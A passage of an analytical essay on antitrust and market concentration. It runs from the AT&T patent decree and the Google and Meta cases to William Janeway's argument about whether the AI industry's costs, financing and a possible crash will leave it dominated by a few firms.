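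Opponents of reform think this difficulty justifies caution. Instagram might have failed on its own, and YouTube was losing money and facing copyright claims when Google bought it. Many investors fund start-ups in the hope of selling them to a larger company, so a ban on such sales could mean fewer start-ups. Kurz takes nearly the opposite view, that such sales end competition. The opponents' objection is strong against a general ban on acquisitions but much weaker against stopping a dominant company from buying its closest rivals, since the founders could still sell to someone else.

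The opponents also argue that a company may be large because it is better. The economist Harold Demsetz made this case in the 1970s, when many of his colleagues took high profits in concentrated industries as a sign of monopoly. Large companies can also fail in new markets, as Google did with its social network, Google+. Breaking up a network might make it less useful. And a special regulator for digital companies could end up serving them. Janeway's own history gives some reason to worry about this, because in his account the Interstate Commerce Commission ended the railroads' price wars, as their bondholders wanted. If the platforms are as politically powerful as he and Kurz believe, they would surely try to influence a new agency.

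### Free patents and payment for data

The 1956 consent decree is the most successful remedy Janeway discusses. It kept AT&T out of computing and required the company to license its existing patents free of charge. AT&T kept its telephone business and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Janeway, following McNamee, says the public received something of "enormous, if unquantifiable, value".

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured some of the decree's effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017). The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. The researchers counted how often other companies' later patents cited these patents and compared that with citations of similar patents that AT&T did not own. Over the first five years, citations rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual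 inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. The researchers estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars.

However, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anybody else's telephones. A rival could now use the patents to build a telephone, but it still couldn't sell one to AT&T's customers. The government had wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but gave up after the Department of Defense lobbied for the company. The published version of the paper (2020) also concludes that the decree caused a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

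This is good evidence that a monopolist's patents can hold back small companies, and weaker evidence that free licensing can end a monopoly. It may also overstate what licensing would do alone. The companies that used the patents in computing knew the decree kept AT&T out of their business, so they could invest without fearing competition from the largest private corporation in the world.

Janeway draws on a proposal about data from *Radical Markets*, a book by the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl. They suggest treating data as something people supply for hire, like labour or capital, so that platforms would have to pay for it. Janeway calls this "genuinely creative" and says it would transform the digital economy.

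Requiring platforms to pay users for their data would change who gets the money, but it is less clear whether it would increase competition. Suppose a platform earns $50 a year from each user and has to pay each one $10 for their data. The users are better off, but a new company has to pay them too, and it has less money than the platform. The proposal would help a newcomer more if users could sell the same records to several companies. Data is well suited to this because one company's use of it doesn't prevent another's, and copying it costs almost nothing. The payments might be very small, though, since one more person's records add little to a platform that already has millions.

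### Google and Meta in court

The Justice Department sued Google over web search in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on such deals in 2021. Mehta also found that Google received nine times as many queries each day as all its rivals combined, and that this gave it an advantage in improving its results. This is essentially Janeway's feedback loop, although the experiment on Bing suggests the advantage is smaller than one would expect from that ratio.

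In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and allowed it to keep paying for default placement as long as the contracts were not exclusive. He later limited default contracts to one year. Google also has to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, but it does not have to share its advertising data. The order therefore addresses only part of Janeway's loop, since a rival could improve its search results and still find it hard to earn as much from each search. The AT&T evidence also suggests that access to Google's data will not do much for a search company that cannot reach users.

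Generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT that write their own answers, was one reason for Judge Mehta's restraint. He wrote that no witness at the original trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but that it was central to the hearings on remedies. By then, he thought, AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He did not find that chatbots had replaced search engines. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, Google's AI app, so that Google could not repeat its strategy there. Google and the Justice Department both appealed in early 2026.

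The ruling fits Kurz's theory better than it might seem. Kurz accepts that incumbents become vulnerable when an entirely new kind of technology arrives, but he thinks this happens only about once a century. Mehta was relying on such a change to achieve some of what a break-up would have achieved.

The FTC's case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, went worse for the government. The agency sued in December 2020, arguing that the company had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. He held that it had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whatever it might have had earlier, and he found that TikTok and YouTube now competed with Meta. Only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7 percent of the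 time they spent on Instagram, went to looking at posts from friends. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

Boasberg did not decide whether the purchases had harmed competition when Facebook made them. Janeway's criticism helps explain this gap. In 2012 Instagram was too small for anyone to prove how losing it as a competitor would affect the market, and by 2025 the market had changed so much that any earlier monopoly no longer mattered to the case.

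TikTok's success is still evidence against the idea that only the state can restore competition. It reached a huge audience despite Facebook's network effects and data. But TikTok was not a typical start-up. Its owner, ByteDance, already had very popular apps in China, where Facebook is blocked, and could use their revenue to pay for expansion abroad.

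## Whether AI will concentrate in a few firms

ByteDance could pay for TikTok's expansion out of its other businesses. Building a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) takes far more money, and investors have supplied it without knowing whether the business will ever earn it back. Janeway examines this problem in his November 2025 essay *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, which seems to be his fullest statement on AI. The essay concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, which write by predicting the next small piece of text. He asks whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of these models, and what will happen to prices if several are about equally good. He does not predict a monopoly, and he describes the outcome as "impossible to call".

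### The cost argument

Janeway groups AI with railways and power grids, where heavy upfront spending and low marginal cost made price competition ruinous. He writes that the result has repeatedly been "regulated monopolies, cartels", or some other agreement to restrain trade.

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, serving customers costs $1 per unit of use, and customers want 10 billion units a year. A single company serving the whole market spends $20 billion, or $2 a unit. Four equal companies each spend $10 billion on training but sell only 2.5 billion units, so their average cost is $5 a unit. Each would still rather sell another unit for $1.10 than lose the sale. If competition drives the price down to $1, revenue covers only the cost of serving, and each company loses the $10 billion it spent on training.

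Some of them will then give up, merge or agree to keep prices high. At $3 a unit, customers pay $20 billion more than the cost of serving them, which is enough to train two companies' models but not four. By this argument, a few firms would remain, not necessarily one. The argument also depends on the size of the market. If demand grew tenfold and training still cost $10 billion, four companies would have an average cost of $1.40, only 30 cents above a monopolist's. If training costs grew tenfold as well, the average costs would return to $5 and $2. AI companies have so far spent more on each generation of models, so a growing market may not support more of them.

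The railway analogy is weakest on the cost of serving customers. One more passenger on a half-empty train costs almost nothing, but every answer from a large model uses expensive chips and electricity. Janeway mentions the models' "insatiable appetite for computing power", which fits awkwardly with an argument about low marginal cost. If serving cost $4 a unit in the example, a monopolist's average cost would be $5 and each of four firms' would be $8, so the monopolist's would be 37.5 percent lower instead of 60 percent. Shortages of computing power also discourage price wars, because a company whose data centres are full can't serve the customers it would win by cutting its price.

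Models also go out of date much faster than railways. Track laid in the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s, according to Kshirsagar in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, while a rival can outclass a frontier model within months. This helps challengers, since the leader has to pay for the next model too, but a company that can't afford one generation of models may never catch up. A bankrupt railroad could keep running trains and undercutting its rivals because its track was already paid for. A price war in AI might end sooner, with the richest companies left, because a bankrupt developer would soon have little worth selling.

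### Cheap models, small models and advertising

In his essay, Janeway considers several ways the industry could develop. The first is commoditisation, in which rival models become interchangeable and their makers compete mainly on price. Selling AI output would then be a low-margin business, however useful the output was.

Some evidence from early 2026 points the other way. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the text of a speech to a European Parliament event, cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech comparing closed models with open ones, whose trained parameters others can download and run. Closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, which implies that customers paid about six times as much per unit of use for them, although the open models often performed comparably. The speech attributes this to lock-in, because developers build their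 software around one company's model and switching is expensive and risky. Some customers may instead have paid more because they needed the better model, which would be weaker evidence of market power than lock-in.

The second possibility is that large institutions build small models for particular tasks, using carefully chosen data. Janeway gives JPMorgan and government agencies as examples, and expects such models to make fewer errors and need less supervision. The economic historian Brad DeLong agreed in a reply published the same day, *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*. He argues that a system answering questions from a trusted database doesn't need to be enormous, and gives programming assistants as the best example of the approach. Since then, coding has mostly moved toward frontier models instead. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore,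 2026) reports that the most promising source of AI revenue has been businesses paying for frontier coding tools.

Finally, AI companies could compete for consumers' attention and sell advertising. They would then be competing with the established platforms, including some whose owners had invested in them. Janeway doubted that OpenAI could charge enough for ChatGPT when Google and Apple already offered free browsers with AI assistants. He also considered advertising a mature market, so a newcomer would mostly have to take revenue from other companies.

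AI could also reduce advertising revenue. DeLong's *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences* pointed out in August 2025 that a search engine earns money when people look through a page of results, which they have no reason to do if a chatbot answers at once. Google seems to have run into this problem. Its market value fell by half a trillion dollars in one day in October 2026, after search advertising grew more slowly than expected. Landymore attributes the slowdown to Google's difficulty in making money from AI search features, which also draw users away from its traditional advertisements.

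Janeway thinks the bubble will end when investors recognise that the industry "is splintering rather than consolidating". If he is right, they have been paying for future market power as well as for useful technology. An industry with 30 competitors could prosper and serve its customers very well while its shareholders suffer ruinous losses.

### Who is paying for the boom

Some of the money invested in AI circulates among the same companies. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends it renting computers from a cloud company, which uses the rent to buy the chipmaker's chips. The cloud company and the chipmaker each report $10 billion in sales, but nobody outside the three companies has bought anything. Janeway saw such a loop connecting the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and developers such as OpenAI. Sales figures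 overstate demand until the developer finds customers, though the chips are real and the investment can still pay off if those customers come later.

Circular financing can keep more developers in business than customers' spending would support, which makes the market look less concentrated for a while. But it also gives large companies a stake in their potential competitors. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* draws on a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission staff report to argue that deals exchanging cloud services for shares bind the most promising developers to the firms they might displace. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has since become less dependent on such investors. It went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. But it still relies on other companies for computing power, and Kshirsagar described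 it as running mainly on Amazon's cloud.

In 2025 most of the investment still came from the large technology companies' own cash, and Janeway saw only the first signs of heavy borrowing, such as Oracle's debt package of about $38 billion. Borrowing has since grown quickly. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble* puts the debt financing of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $570 billion in 2026. Landymore reports that some estimates of total spending on AI infrastructure are as high as $800 billion a year.

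The borrowing will probably have to grow. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, published by the think tank Janeway co-founded, cites a JPMorgan estimate that cash flows and high-grade bonds could probably cover the roughly $700 billion that data centres needed in 2026. The bank expected the need to exceed $1.4 trillion by 2030, more than those sources could supply. The investor Ruchir Sharma also worries about leases and other obligations that don't appear on balance sheets. According to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese summary of his October essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he expects this hidden debt to grow by about $3 trillion over ten years. Janeway judges a boom's danger by whether speculation is mainly in shares or in credit, and by that test this one has become more dangerous since he wrote.

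DeLong instead thinks the platforms spend so much to insure their existing businesses. Suppose a platform earns $50 billion a year from search and sees a one in five chance that someone else's chatbot will destroy that business. It would be worth spending up to $10 billion a year to remove the danger, even if the platform's own chatbot never earned anything. DeLong expected the profits to go mainly to suppliers such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, and to outsiders who invent new services.

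In his reply to Janeway, DeLong calls the essay very good as far as it goes but "greatly oversimplified". He argues that defensive investment makes the boom larger and reduces the chance that anyone will earn much from the models, so users could gain the most. He compares the ability to question a database in ordinary language to the spread of literacy, and expects competition to keep it cheap. Lasting profits, in his view, would come from private data, reliability and fitting AI into customers' work. He also fears that companies will use the same technology to capture people's attention.

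His optimism about users may depend on the defensive spending continuing. In the example with four developers, a platform protecting its search business might accept a $10 billion loss every year, while three independent companies could not. Customers would pay $1 a unit until the independents closed, and the platform could then raise its price. The prediction of thin margins also has a problem, because similar products don't always lead to low profits. Renting out computers looks like a commodity business too, but in August 2025 DeLong admitted that he did not understand why Amazon's cloud business was so profitable.

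### What a crash would do to competition

Janeway's history of bubbles suggests that new players would take over after a crash. But Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, draws on the history of the railroads to warn that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust unless regulators act first (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026).

The history of infrastructure supports Wheeler's view. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, describes how American railroads consolidated after the Panic of 1873, until seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track in the early 1900s. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, and regional monopolies took over the industry. After the dot-com crash, Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt telecoms companies and Verizon absorbed MCI, the former WorldCom.

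The new players Janeway describes mostly used infrastructure they didn't own. Montgomery Ward sent goods by rail, and Amazon and Google sent data over other companies' cables. Both accounts can therefore be true of the same crash, because fewer companies can end up owning the network while many new ones build on it.

This is less likely to happen in AI if the owners of the infrastructure also control its uses. A railroad could not easily take up farming, and it charged by weight and distance, not by how profitable a crop was. An AI company can see which of its customers' applications are succeeding and launch competing ones. It also charges more as an application grows, with no regulator limiting its rates. Kshirsagar thinks these differences could let infrastructure owners keep gains that used to spread through the economy. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop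 Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, also argue that control of the infrastructure will determine whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build the applications.

A newcomer might not be able to buy useful equipment cheaply after a crash. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips last one to three years before wear or newer designs make them uncompetitive, and he expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have the cash to keep replacing them. His estimate may be too low, since cloud companies' accounts have generally assumed five or six years. Buildings and grid connections last much longer. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply after a bust. This would bring in new owners, but owning a data centre would not make them competitors to AI developers such as OpenAI.

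Wheeler's scenario seems more likely for frontier models, and Janeway's for the applications built on them. A crash would cut off funding for developers that depend on outside investors, while Google and Microsoft would still have their older businesses. American merger law also sometimes lets a company buy a failing rival when no less harmful buyer is available, so acquisitions could be easiest to make during a crash, when competition would be weakest.

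Companies might also try to limit competition even if there is no crash. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the largest American AI companies would like to stop competing with one another and get protection from Chinese competitors, and that their warnings about AI may help them do so. This is close to the cartel in Janeway's history. But a company can benefit from a necessary safety rule, so its motive doesn't show whether the rule is good.

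### Customers and rivals in late 2026

OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to figures Janeway cites. Losses like these are consistent with the cost argument, but a young company building capacity ahead of demand would lose money too.

The investors who bought Anthropic's shares evidently do not expect ruinous competition. A value of about $1.5 trillion makes sense only if the company can keep its prices well above its costs. Landymore reports that David Yoffie, a professor at Harvard Business School, said no company had ever grown so big so fast. But a share price reflects investors' expectations rather than the company's earnings, and technology shares had been falling for weeks before the sale.

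Anthropic's rise also shows that OpenAI's early lead did not keep rivals out of the market, even if only a few companies can afford to compete.

Open-weight models also limit what AI companies can charge. A frontier model's lead may be worth a lot to a company doing difficult research but very little to one summarising invoices. Landymore reports that many business customers, alarmed by their bills, have capped their AI spending or started using cheaper Chinese models alongside others.

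This competition depends on companies continuing to give their models away, although nobody could take back the models already published. Kshirsagar suggests that new companies might build on those models after a crash. Anyone running an open-weight model needs computing power, and Brookings reports that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity. Open models can therefore weaken the market power of AI developers without reducing that of the cloud companies very much.

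### Janeway's premises a year later

Janeway based his doubts about revenue partly on a survey by MIT's Project NANDA, which found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He acknowledged that it was less rigorous than a peer-reviewed study that had found a 15 percent productivity gain in customer service. Sources' *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop* describes the survey as more nuanced than the headlines about it. Since the 2025 survey, businesses have bought AI on a scale that is hard to reconcile with near-universal failure. Their spending doesn't prove that they are earning a return, though, and the new spending caps suggest that some are not.

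His point about unreliable output is harder to judge. He argued that language models inevitably make random errors, and that checking AI-written code could take up the time saved in writing it. But businesses have been most willing to pay for coding tools, so many of them must think the tools save time even after checking. Code may be easier to check than other output, because a programmer can run it to see whether it works. His argument is stronger for legal research, which has no such test.

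The estimate that only about 11 million people paid for ChatGPT is now the least useful of Janeway's premises, because it doesn't cover how much businesses would spend. At $20 a month each, those people would pay $220 million a month, while Landymore mentions one company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a month. But most individual users may still pay nothing. OpenAI would then need to make money from them through advertising or some other means, while competing with companies that can afford to give their assistants away.
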